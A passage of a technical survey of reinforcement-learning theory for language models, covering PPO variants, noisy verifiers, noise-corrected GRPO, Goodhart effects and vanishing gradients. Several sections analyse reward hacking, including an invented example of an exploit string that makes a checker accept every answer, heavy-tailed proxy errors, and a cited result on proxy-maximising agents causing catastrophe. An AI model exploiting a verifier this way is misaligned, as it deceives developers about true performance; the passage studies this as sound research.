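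### The cost of each round

Theorem 3.1 applies to any type of policy, but it doesn't include a method for reaching the required accuracy. Huang and colleagues therefore analyse simplified versions of existing algorithms. The first, PPO-NoClip, samples a batch from the current policy at the start of each round, then takes many gradient steps on it. As these steps move the policy away from the one that produced the batch, the algorithm corrects for the mismatch with the probability ratio of the whole response. It also applies a KL penalty towards that earlier policy.

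The penalty must be strong enough to keep the policy close to both the reference and the target. Huang and colleagues set $\beta$ equal to a constant $B$, which bounds the size of the rewards in their model. They prove that the policy then gives any response less than $e^8$ (about 3,000) times its probability under the reference. The target can give a response at most $e^4$ (about 55) times its probability under the current policy. Within these limits, a small gradient implies that the round is nearly solved, an implication that fails when coverage collapses.

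PPO-NoClip reaches a target error of $\varepsilon$ with high probability, using

$$\widetilde O\!\left(\frac{\mathcal C B^3}{\varepsilon^3}\right)\ \text{gradient steps}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \widetilde O\!\left(\frac{\mathcal C B^3\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{\varepsilon^3}\right)\ \text{samples},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure, and the tilde hides constants and logarithms. These bounds grow polynomially as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, whereas REINFORCE with a fixed reference can need exponentially many steps.

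For the example above with $B=1$, the step bound is 80,000 if the hidden factors are set to 1, but those factors are large. The number of steps per round is on the order of one divided by the KL tolerance. That is about 12 million steps here, or about 700 million over 60 rounds. With 1,000 features, the sample bound is about 80 million before including any hidden factors. Ordinary runs take few steps per batch and often have no KL penalty, so they are far from meeting the conditions of the guarantee.

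Huang and colleagues also analyse PPO-Lite, which adds clipping. In their analysis, clipping prevents a few responses with extreme ratios from dominating the estimate, so the necessary batch size no longer depends on how large the ratios become. It doesn't make the optimisation easier. Their clipping range for rewards of at most 1 is 0.14 to 7.4, far wider than PPO's usual 0.8 to 1.2, because a narrower range could cut off the target itself. The guarantee assumes that some procedure solves each clipped problem accurately, and it bounds the number of samples but not the number of gradient steps.

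Another family of algorithms, including those behind the Kimi language models, fits the logarithm of the probability ratio to the reward by least squares. One common version subtracts the policy's average reward as a baseline. This makes the problem convex in the model that Huang and colleagues study, so every stationary point in a round is optimal, but it biases the solution towards the old policy. A stronger penalty controls the bias but requires more rounds. The step bound for the same example becomes about 640,000, ignoring hidden factors, which is eight times the bound for PPO-NoClip. Comparing two responses to the same prompt removes the baseline and the bias, and brings the bound back to 80,000.

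### Frozen features and a linear reward

The step bounds require a linear softmax policy, in which a response's logit is $\phi(x,y)\cdot\theta$, with fixed features $\phi$ and trainable weights $\theta$. They also require the reward to be a fixed linear function of the same features, $r(x,y)=\phi(x,y)\cdot\theta_*$ for some unknown $\theta_*$.

Together, these assumptions make every target policy reachable. Multiplying the policy by $e^{r/\beta}$ adds $r/\beta$ to each logit, which is the same as adding $\theta_*/\beta$ to the weights. Without estimation error, every round would therefore move the weights in the same direction, so the algorithm only has to estimate that direction from samples.

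For a verifier that returns 0 or 1, the second assumption is very strong. It means that one weighted sum of the starting model's features equals 1 for every correct response and 0 for every wrong one, across all prompts. Training would then only have to make the policy act on a distinction that the frozen features already capture. Pretraining may supply part of this information, but the theorem would not cover a model that had to develop new features to recognise a correct solution, or a verifier whose mistakes are not linear in the existing features.

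Huang and colleagues describe frozen features as a useful but simplified model and expect the main ideas to hold more widely. Their case for resetting the reference is stronger than their numerical bounds because it relies on Theorem 3.1, which doesn't depend on the linear model. No one has yet proved that ordinary training can solve each round accurately enough for language models.

| Proof | Keeps from practice | Drops or assumes | Guarantee |
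|---|---|---|---|
| Suk and Duan | Shared weights, response length, 0-or-1 rewards | No clipping; assumes positive alignment and a step size matched to it | Success rate rises with cumulative alignment |
| Mroueh | Normalised advantages, KL penalty to a fixed reference | No clipping or length division; main recursion assumes exact solution of every round over all policies | Success rate above the reference policy's; convergence to a fixed point under further conditions |
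| Ge and colleagues | Normalisation for each prompt, many prompts | Exact gradients, one correct response per prompt, no interaction between prompts | Gradient becomes small, with a better bound than REINFORCE if success rates are mostly high or low |
| Pang and Jin, as Suk and Duan describe it | GRPO-style training | Treats each response as one unit, so length plays no part | Bound on the size of the gradient |
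| Huang and colleagues, Theorem 3.1 | Capable starting model, KL penalty, any type of policy | Assumes very accurate solution of every round | Expected reward within a chosen error of the maximum |
| Huang and colleagues, PPO-NoClip | Sampled responses, several steps per batch, KL penalty with resets | No clipping; frozen features; fixed reward linear in them; far more steps per batch than usual | The same, with polynomial numbers of steps and samples |
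| Huang and colleagues, PPO-Lite | Sampled responses, clipping, KL penalty with resets | A policy class that contains every target; assumes accurate solution of every round | The same, with a polynomial number of samples but no bound on steps |

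## Theory for rewards that are noisy, wrong or changing

Every guarantee so far concerns the reward the algorithm receives. Developers want to raise the true reward, the quality they care about, but they train on a proxy reward, the number that the verifier or reward model returns. Some differences between the two only slow training, while others change the policy it ends with.

### Noise that averages to zero

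Suppose that the observed reward is $r(x,y)+\xi$, where the noise $\xi$ averages zero for every response. Scores from human raters might behave like this if they scatter evenly around the right value. The average gradient stays the same:

$$\mathbb E\big[(r+\xi)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb E\big[r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Such noise therefore doesn't change the objective or its optimum. Mei and colleagues' 2023 theorem for sampled gradients allows it, provided the observed rewards stay within fixed limits.

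Noise in the reward adds variance to the gradient estimate. With 0-or-1 rewards and a success rate of 50%, the reward has a variance of 0.25. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 adds another 0.25, so an equally accurate gradient requires roughly twice as many samples. At a success rate of 1%, the variance without noise is about 0.01, so the same noise requires about 26 times as many samples.

GRPO can also magnify very small noise. If all eight responses in a group are wrong, a noiseless reward produces no update. Noise of even 0.01 makes the eight rewards differ, and dividing by their standard deviation turns those differences into advantages of ordinary size. If the noise has the same distribution for every response, each advantage is zero on average and training isn't biased, but prompts that would have produced no update now produce random ones.

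### Verifiers that err at random

A verifier that returns only 0 or 1 can't have zero-mean errors, because a mistake about a wrong response always raises the reward and a mistake about a correct one always lowers it. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describe such a verifier by its false-positive rate $\rho^+$ (the share of wrong responses that it accepts) and its false-negative rate $\rho^-$ (the share of correct responses that it rejects). If these rates don't depend on anything else about the response, the observed reward $\tilde r$ satisfies

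$$\mathbb E[\tilde r\mid r]=\rho^+ + s\,r,\qquad s=1-\rho^+-\rho^- .$$

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, the average observed reward is $0.1+0.7r$. This is 0.1 for a wrong response ($r=0$) and 0.8 for a correct one ($r=1$), so correct responses still score higher on average. The constant 0.1 has no effect on the average gradient, which keeps its direction and shrinks to 70% of its length. If the coefficient of $r$ were zero, the verifier would accept right and wrong responses equally often, and if it were negative, training would lower the success rate.

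Gupta and Joshi report error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no wrong ones, so $s$ was about 0.90. A language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct responses and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so $s$ was about 0.50.

Verifiers with the same $s$ can add very different amounts of noise. On a prompt with a 1% success rate, a verifier with 30% false negatives and no false positives gives rewards with a variance of about 0.007. With 30% false positives and no false negatives, the variance is about 0.21, and only about 3% of the accepted responses are correct. The average gradient is the same in both cases, but the second case takes about 30 times as many samples to estimate it equally well. On a prompt that the policy solves 99% of the time, false negatives add more noise than false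 positives.

With a KL penalty, even random errors change the optimum, because they shrink the reward but not the penalty. Multiplying the reward by $s$ has the same effect as raising the penalty's strength from $\beta$ to $\beta/s$. In the earlier example, with a reference success rate of 25% and $\beta=0.5$, the limiting success rate falls from 71% to 57%.

For GRPO, the division by the standard deviation complicates matters. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that random errors multiply its average reward gradient on a prompt by

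$$s\,\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the true and observed rewards. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, this factor is 0.70 at a success rate of 50%, 0.23 at 1% and 0.17 at 99%. Verifier errors keep the observed rewards varying on prompts with extreme success rates, which removes most of GRPO's extra weight on those prompts.

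El Mansouri and colleagues also add verifier errors to Mroueh's recursion for GRPO with a fixed reference policy. They prove that the success rate stays above the reference policy's, but that the fixed point is lower than with clean rewards. In the earlier example, these error rates lower the fixed point from almost 100% to about 88%. They conclude that more training can't recover the clean optimum. This is true for a fixed $\beta$, but a weaker penalty would raise the fixed point.

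### Noise-corrected GRPO

If the developer knows the error rates, a correction familiar from supervised learning with mislabelled data makes the reward right on average:

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\rho^+}{s}.$$

In the example, an accepted response gets a reward of about 1.29 and a rejected one gets about −0.14. The average reward is then $0.8\times1.29-0.2\times0.14\approx1$ for a correct response and zero for a wrong one.

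In GRPO this correction cancels out, because subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes any constant shift or positive rescaling of the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also change the divisor. They subtract the part due to verifier errors from the variance of a group's corrected rewards, then divide by the square root of the remainder. This estimate can be fragile. On a prompt with a 1% success rate, the algorithm must estimate a true variance of about 0.01 as the difference between 0.195 and 0.185, using only a few responses. The difference can come out negative, and the algorithm then substitutes a small positive number.

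Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the reward correction alone restores the clean gradient on average. But if all prompts share one pair of error rates, as in the paper's experiments, the correction only divides the advantage by $s$ and can't identify which verdicts were wrong. With plain gradient steps, a developer could get the same update without the correction by raising the learning rate from $\eta$ to $\eta/s$ and lowering the KL penalty from $\beta$ to $s\beta$.

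El Mansouri and colleagues first tested the method by flipping correct verdicts at known rates. With Dr. GRPO, the correction raised accuracy in all sixteen combinations of model and error rates. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, for five of them.

| Model and problems | False positives / false negatives | Clean rewards | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 10% / 20% | 74.33 | 69.40 | 71.17 |
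| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 40% / 50% | 74.33 | 48.38 | 56.34 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 10% / 20% | 65.69 | 59.84 | 71.04 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 30% / 40% | 52.24 | 24.87 | 31.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 30% / 40% | 52.76 | 52.56 | 53.02 |

In the third row, a corrected run beats training on clean rewards by more than five points. Removing bias can't explain this, because the corrected gradient matches the clean one only on average and is noisier. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. Gupta and Joshi point out that these runs used a fixed number of passes over the data, a KL penalty and no clipping. Restoring clipping in a short test raised the uncorrected result by about six points, so part of the apparent harm from noise may come from the set-up.

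The second set of experiments used existing reward models with unknown error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the rates on a fifth of GSM8K, after altering numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong. One reward model had 21.6% false positives and 32.4% false negatives, and the other had 2.0% and 39.2%. With Dr. GRPO, the correction raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points. On programming problems, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points. The estimated rates may not hold during training, because a policy's own mistakes can look more convincing than answers with altered numbers.

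The paper's GRPO experiments include an accidental control, a version that corrects the rewards but still divides by their ordinary standard deviation. By the paper's own argument, this correction leaves the update unchanged. Yet the version's accuracy differed from uncorrected GRPO's by 3.7 points with one reward model (72.82% against 76.47%) and by 0.8 with the other. El Mansouri and colleagues take the 3.7-point drop as proof that the method needs both corrections. If the implementation matches the description, the drop is variation between runs, and it is larger than the gains of 2.7 and 2.8 points reported for the full method.

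*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same reward correction and an alternative that needs only the false-negative rate, $\rho^-$. The alternative gives accepted responses a weight of $\rho^-$ and rejected ones $\rho^- - 1$. With 20% false negatives, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8, which is the observed reward minus a fixed baseline of 0.8. Subtracting a fixed baseline leaves the average gradient the same as with the uncorrected reward, but it changes the update from each sample. Correct responses now get an average weight of zero, and the policy learns by making wrong responses less likely. Cai and colleagues report that both methods come close to noise-free training, and that the second is more stable under heavy noise. A change of baseline could well have this effect on sampled training.

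### Errors that depend on the response

Rule-based checkers are mostly deterministic programs, so one that wrongly rejects a particular answer will reject it every time. A false-negative rate of 20% is therefore an average over the responses the current policy produces, and it changes as the policy learns. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that caught 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that such errors violate their assumptions and leave some bias in the corrected gradient.

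When training uses a proxy reward, the policy gradient is the gradient of the expected proxy reward. A convergence theorem still applies, but it guarantees that training converges to the proxy's optimum, which may differ from the optimum of the intended reward.

False negatives are often harmless to that optimum. If a checker accepts "1/2" and rejects "0.5", a policy can still answer every question correctly by always writing fractions. A false positive is more dangerous because it gives a wrong response the highest proxy reward. If the checker also sometimes rejects correct responses, a wrong response that it always accepts becomes the only optimum.

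The following example is an invented illustration of that case, not a published result.

| Response | True reward | Proxy reward | Initial probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0.499 |
| Exploit | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |

The exploit could be a string that makes the checker return 1 for every question. Suppose each response has its own logit and training uses exact gradients of the average proxy reward. Agarwal and colleagues' theorem then guarantees that the policy converges to the exploit, which has a true reward of zero.

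Getting there takes a very long time. The proxy rewards are the same as in the earlier three-response example, where the best response at first became rarer. Here the exploit takes the place of that response. Following the gradient with a learning rate of 2/5 gives approximately these results.

| Updates | Probability of the correct response | Probability of the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
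| 150 | 99% | 0.02% |
| 10,000 | 99.98% | 0.002% |
| 2.4 million | 99.9996% | 0.0003% |
| 9.4 million | 50% | 50% |

The exploit becomes steadily rarer for the first 2.4 million updates. It overtakes the correct response another seven million updates later, rising from 1% to 99% within about 2,700 updates. A run of a few thousand updates would therefore end with a nearly perfect policy, even though the theorem correctly predicts that training eventually fails completely. The delay is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the exploit's initial probability, so an exploit that starts at 1% takes over after about 90,000 updates.

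Faster algorithms remove this protection. Each natural-gradient update with a step size of 1 multiplies the ratio of the exploit's probability to the correct response's by $e^{0.1}$, so the exploit overtakes the correct response after 63 updates. Huang and colleagues' method of resetting the reference policy, with exact rounds and $\beta=1$, produces the same sequence of policies. It prevents coverage collapse by protecting the response with the highest proxy reward, which here is the exploit.

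GRPO's normalisation also weakens the protection if the proxy is a graded score. In a group of 16 where one exploit gets a reward of 1 and fifteen correct responses get 0.9, the exploit's advantage is about 3.9, the same as for a single success among fifteen failures. The small difference in reward no longer keeps the update small, so sampling the exploit once by chance could start its takeover much earlier than the exact gradient would.

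A fixed KL penalty can help. With $\beta=0.05$, the penalised optimum gives the exploit a probability of about 1.5%, because the exploit's extra reward of 0.1 is too small to offset the penalty for moving so far from the starting model. The probability rises to about 98% when $\beta=0.01$.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves two results with a similar lesson in a more general setting. The first is that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an enormous amount of information about the true reward. The second is that, for any amount of information the designers supply, some proxy improves on the starting performance if they constrain the agent enough. The second result doesn't show whether a developer's particular verifier is such a proxy.

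### Heavy-tailed errors under a KL penalty

The penalty works in the illustration partly because the proxy reward can't exceed 1, but many reward models have no maximum. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error, and shows that the outcome depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a>0$.

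The main theorem is that with heavy-tailed rewards, a policy can have both an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. For example, suppose the reference policy's errors exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. A new policy raises the total probability of responses with errors above $t$ to $10/t$ and otherwise behaves as before. These responses have an average error of $1.5t$, so the average proxy reward rises by about 15, whatever the value of $t$.

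The KL divergence caused by this change shrinks as $t$ grows. With $t=10{,}000$, the new policy produces extreme responses 0.1% of the time, and the divergence is about 0.02. With $t=1{,}000{,}000$, it produces them 0.001% of the time, and the divergence is about 0.0003. Replacing 10 with a larger number makes the gain as large as desired, so no value of $\beta$ is high enough to prevent it. If the true reward is light-tailed, it can't increase much under a policy so close to the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

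Light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward have a different effect. Suppose that under the reference policy $V$ is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and $X$ is normal with a standard deviation of 3. At the optimum for $\beta=0.5$, the average true reward has risen by 2 and the average error by 18. Most of the apparent improvement is error, but weakening the penalty further would keep raising the average true reward, without limit.

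The heavy-tailed theorem shows that bad policies with a high penalised reward exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on the training dynamics, and they consider it more likely that reward and divergence both grow. Sampling makes these policies hard to find. In the example, the reference policy produces an error above 10,000 once in a trillion responses, so a sampled gradient would almost never reinforce such a response directly. Reinforcing less extreme responses could still lead the policy there, because all responses share the same weights. A bounded reward rules out this failure, but the exploit in the illustration shows that bounded rewards can fail in other ways.

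Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy-tailed rewards. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. If a policy produced the top-scoring sequence 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so rarer ones with more extreme scores could still exist.

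The reassuring light-tailed result needs the error to be independent of the true reward, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds. Other researchers have measured over-optimisation, where the true reward falls as the proxy rises, and independent light-tailed errors wouldn't produce it. A counterexample in the paper shows what dependence can do. The true reward is normal, but errors occur only when it lies between −1 and 1. Selecting ever higher proxy rewards then mostly selects large errors, so the true reward stays bounded. (The paper gives its limit as 0. It should be 1, because a higher true reward within that interval makes a high total more likely.)

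*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) draws a similar distinction using the same additive model. Normally distributed errors weaken the link between proxy and goal only slightly, while heavier tails can make further optimisation harmful. This happens if the errors have their thickest tail where the goal is very low, because the highest proxy scores then come from those cases. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that goal and error are independent, and find that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both are light-tailed. This result is more optimistic than Kwa and colleagues' counterexample, although even in that counterexample selection leaves the true reward above its initial average of 0.

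One direct reply to Kwa and colleagues replaces the KL penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence, which for an order $\alpha>1$ is

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\!\alpha}\right].$$

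A divergence that raises the probability ratio to a power heavily penalizes amplifying very rare responses. In the example with tail $1/t^3$, the order-2 divergence is about 13.8 for $t=10{,}000$ and 18.4 for $t=1{,}000{,}000$, so it grows as the policies become more extreme, even though their KL divergence is close to zero. If the smallest error in that example is 1, limiting the order-2 divergence to 1 keeps the rise in average error below about 1.2.

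Zhang and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind for errors whose tails fall at least as fast as $e^{-t^\theta}$, up to scaling, for some $\theta>0$. This covers many heavy-tailed distributions, but not power laws like the one in the example. The Rényi penalty also did better than KL in their experiments with artificial heavy-tailed rewards and with searches for high-scoring token sequences. The theorem limits how far the proxy can inflate, but doesn't show that the true reward improves.

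### How well a policy can follow a changing reward

When developers revise the reward during training, the optimum moves. The inequality behind Mei and colleagues' $1/t$ rate gives a simple bound on how closely a policy can follow it. Suppose that each response's reward changes by at most $v$ between updates. The best reward and the policy's average reward can then each change by at most $v$, so the gap $\delta$ between them can grow by at most $2v$. On a single prompt with exact gradients and one logit per response,

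$$\delta_{t+1}\le\delta_t-\tfrac15c^2\delta_t^2+2v,\qquad\text{so in the long run}\quad \delta\le\frac{\sqrt{10\,v}}{c},$$

where $c$ is now a lower limit on the probability of whichever response is currently best. With $c=0.25$ and $v=10^{-6}$, the long-run gap is at most about 0.013. If the reward drifts a hundred times faster, the bound is ten times larger.

The problem is again $c$, which can become tiny when the optimum changes, because a converged policy gives every response except the old best one very little probability. The longer a policy has trained on one reward, the more slowly it adapts to a new one. Suppose two responses have rewards 1 and 0, and training starts from equal probabilities and runs for 1,000 updates before the rewards swap. The policy then needs about another 1,000 updates just to return to equal probabilities, because at any given pair of probabilities, the gradient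 is the same size before and after the swap.

Two-timescale analysis handles changing rewards by making one learner much slower than the other. For example, at update $t$ the policy might use a learning rate of $t^{-0.6}$ and the reward model $1/t$. After a million updates, the policy's rate is about 250 times the reward model's, and the ratio keeps growing. The reward is then almost fixed while the policy adapts to it, and the reward model learns from a policy that has already adapted. The argument requires the policy to settle near the optimum for each fixed reward, which can take exponentially long. Alternating between training the reward model and training the policy has a similar effect only if each policy stage runs nearly to convergence.

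### Reward models trained on the policy's own outputs

In online reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the policy's latest responses, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the policy trains on the new reward. Changing the reward model therefore changes the policy, which changes the data for the next reward model. *SAIL* (2024) points out that most such methods ignore this dependence.

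A bilevel formulation includes this dependence by putting one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem finds the best policy $\theta^*(\phi)$ for a reward model with weights $\phi$. The outer problem chooses $\phi$ so that the reward model predicts human preferences well on responses from $\theta^*(\phi)$. Any exploit the policy uses would then appear in the outer problem's data, where people could mark it down. But ordinary samples may not reveal it in time. At its rarest, the exploit in the illustration would appear about once in 300,000 responses.

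The outer gradient is hard to compute because it depends on how the optimal policy would respond to a small change in the reward model. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) replaces the requirement that the policy be optimal with a penalty for suboptimality, and proves that approximate solutions to the penalized problem are also approximate solutions to the original. *On The Global Convergence Of Online RLHF With Neural Parametrization* (Gaur, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to neural networks. Its algorithm trains one policy on the current reward and another on that reward plus a small multiple of the outer objective. It then uses the difference between the two policies to obtain the part of the gradient that depends on the optimal policy's response.

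Gaur and colleagues claim global convergence with a number of samples proportional to $\varepsilon^{-7/2}$, or ten million for an error of 0.01, ignoring constants. The proof assumes "weak gradient domination", which means roughly that a small gradient implies a nearly optimal value. This assumption excludes the bad stationary points that make global convergence difficult to prove, and it's unclear whether language models satisfy it. The method also requires solving the inner problem accurately twice for every outer step.

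Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, avoid a drifting reward model by not training one. Their algorithm perturbs the policy's weights slightly, asks people to compare responses from the original and perturbed policies, and uses their preferences to estimate the gradient. It assumes a known formula that relates differences in reward to the probability of each preference. The algorithm is proven to converge to a stationary point, with an error bound that includes a term proportional to $d^2\sqrt{\log M}/\sqrt M$, where $d$ is the number of weights and $M$ is the number of people asked about each pair. Even for a policy with only 1,000 weights, bringing that term below 1 requires asking more than $10^{12}$ people about each pair, ignoring constants.

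### A convergence proof for alternating GRPO

*Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation* (Yu, Imani and colleagues, 2026) analyses two policies that train together to fill in tax forms. A generator proposes a value for each line, and a verifier either accepts it or objects, giving an argument and evidence. After an objection, the generator keeps or revises its answer. Each policy's expected reward depends on the other's behaviour, so its objective changes as the other learns.

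Their Theorem 3 shows that, in the long run, alternating GRPO updates follow a pair of differential equations in which both policies move up their own gradients at the same time. If training settles at an isolated, stable point of these equations, both gradients are zero there. They state that this stationarity guarantee doesn't imply global convergence.

The proof assumes smooth objectives, bounded noise, bounded weights, and infinitely many visits to every type of decision. Two further assumptions limit drift and stale data.

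The first concerns the learning rates $\eta_t$, which must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, as with $\eta_t=1/t$. Each generator update is proportional to $\eta_t$ and changes the verifier's gradient by a similar amount. The verifier multiplies that gradient by its own learning rate, so the resulting discrepancy in its update is proportional to $\eta_t^2$. The total discrepancy over training is therefore finite and doesn't affect the long-run path.

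The second assumption is that the bias $b_t$ from stale data and finite groups satisfies

$$\sum_t \eta_t\,\lVert b_t\rVert<\infty .$$

Shrinking the learning rate doesn't by itself keep the sum of learning rate times bias finite. With $\eta_t=1/t$ and a constant bias of 0.01, the sum after $T$ updates is about $0.01\ln T$, which grows without limit. The bias also has to fade, for instance like $1/\sqrt t$. If a run always trains on data a fixed number of updates old, the bias from stale data could fade fast enough, because the policy changes less between updates as the learning rate shrinks. With a constant learning rate, that bias would remain.

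Yu and colleagues' experiments ran for at most 30 steps with the AdamW optimiser, so they don't test a theorem about infinitely many steps of shrinking size. Their larger model, with 8 billion parameters, reached 57% accuracy on held-out forms, compared with 55% for the best method that trained only a generator.

A retrained reward model generally wouldn't meet these conditions. In Yu and colleagues' setting, a fixed tax calculator determines which answers are correct, and only the two policies change. A reward model would be a third learner. Developers typically retrain it in bursts on responses from earlier policies, and each burst can change the rewards by an amount that doesn't shrink as training goes on. The policy's learning rate may be tiny by then, which only makes the policy slower to adapt.

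The theorem could be extended to a reward model trained on fresh comparisons, with a smooth objective, small gradient steps and a shrinking learning rate. Even then, the equations might have no stable point for training to reach. The policy could find one exploit, switch to a second when the retrained reward model penalises the first, and return to the first once newer data no longer contain it.

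## Training experiments on gradient signal, entropy and stale data

Training can stall or collapse even when the reward is fixed and correct. One cause, shown in the exact-gradient proofs, is that the gradient nearly vanishes once a policy almost always gives the same response. In a language model, the gradient can also vanish while the responses still differ widely.

### Prompts with little variation in reward

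Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the exact gradient on a prompt is small whenever the rewards of the policy's responses barely vary. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those rewards, $T$ the response length in tokens and $\gamma$ a limit on how strongly the weights affect the logits, then

$$\lVert\nabla J\rVert\;\le\;6\,T\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3}.$$

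The average reward doesn't appear in this bound. If a policy spreads its probability over thousands of responses that all earn a reward of 0.2, favouring some over others gains nothing. Larger groups would estimate this gradient more accurately, but it would still be small.

Razin and colleagues looked for the effect in GRUE, a collection of seven text-generation datasets. They used PPO to train GPT-2 and T5-base, which are tiny models by current standards. In three of the datasets, many prompts had low average rewards and almost no variation between responses. The starting model often continued the prompt's text instead of doing the task, so its responses all scored about equally badly. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about passages of text, the initial spread of a prompt's rewards correlated at 0.48 with the change in its average reward during PPO training. The correlation was only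 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers.

These correlations could also arise if the algorithm never sampled a good response. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues used three classification tasks with few enough labels to compute exact gradients. They trained each network to spread its probability over several labels per example, then gave one label a reward of 1 and the others −1. If the rewarded label was not one of those initial labels, all the likely labels earned −1, and reinforcement learning made little progress even with exact gradients. Supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward. In a simplified linear model, they proved that the time needed grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma^2$ for reinforcement learning but only like $\ln(1/\sigma)$ for supervised training. Ignoring constants, these terms are 10,000 and about 5 for $\sigma=0.01$.

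Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and entropy bonuses did not solve the problem, but a short supervised phase before reinforcement learning did. On NarrativeQA, a supervised phase with 40% of the usual steps and 1% of the labelled examples let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after the full supervised phase. This gives some experimental support to the theorists' emphasis on a capable starting model. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would restore some weight to prompts whose rewards vary little, but not to groups with identical rewards.

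### Accurate reward models that train slowly

The 2024 bound describes the gradient at only one moment. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a small gradient doesn't grow quickly, because the higher derivatives are small as well. With exact gradients and infinitesimal steps, the time needed to raise expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the average reward variance. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

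Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks correctly. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. If a policy gives a good and a bad answer equally often, a reward model that scores them 0.51 and 0.49 ranks them correctly but produces a reward variance of only 0.0001, compared with 0.25 for scores of 1 and 0. For tabular policies, Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily slowly, while an almost completely inaccurate one raises it fast. The inaccurate model only has to score one good response much higher than all the others.

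Razin and colleagues tested this by training Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, with RLOO, a form of REINFORCE whose baseline is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. They used an existing reward model, in place of human judgement, as the true reward. Five proxy reward models differed in how many of their training comparisons used the starting policy's own responses. A sixth kept the true reward's ranking of responses but shrank the differences between their rewards. They put all the rewards on a common scale, so the differences in variance below aren't just differences in units.

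| Reward used for training | Variance under the starting policy | Accuracy on that policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Proxy, half of the comparisons from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Proxy, no comparisons from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward with squeezed differences | 0.111 | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy could raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward. After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. These correlations come from a handful of rewards, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so we can't infer from them how often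 accuracy is a misleading guide in practice. The size of the effect may also differ under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, whereas RLOO does not.

High variance alone doesn't ensure gains in true reward either. In a second experiment with four public reward models and several starting policies, one reward model produced the highest variance for every policy and the largest gains in proxy reward. But it was inaccurate, and those gains did not carry over to the true reward. The best reward model also differed between starting policies, so no single accuracy ranking can identify the best one for every policy.

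### Entropy and performance

Rewards can vary only if responses vary, which is one reason developers monitor entropy. For a single token, the entropy is $-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$. It is zero if the policy gives one token all the probability and about 0.69 if it splits the probability equally between two. Developers usually average it over the tokens in the policy's responses.

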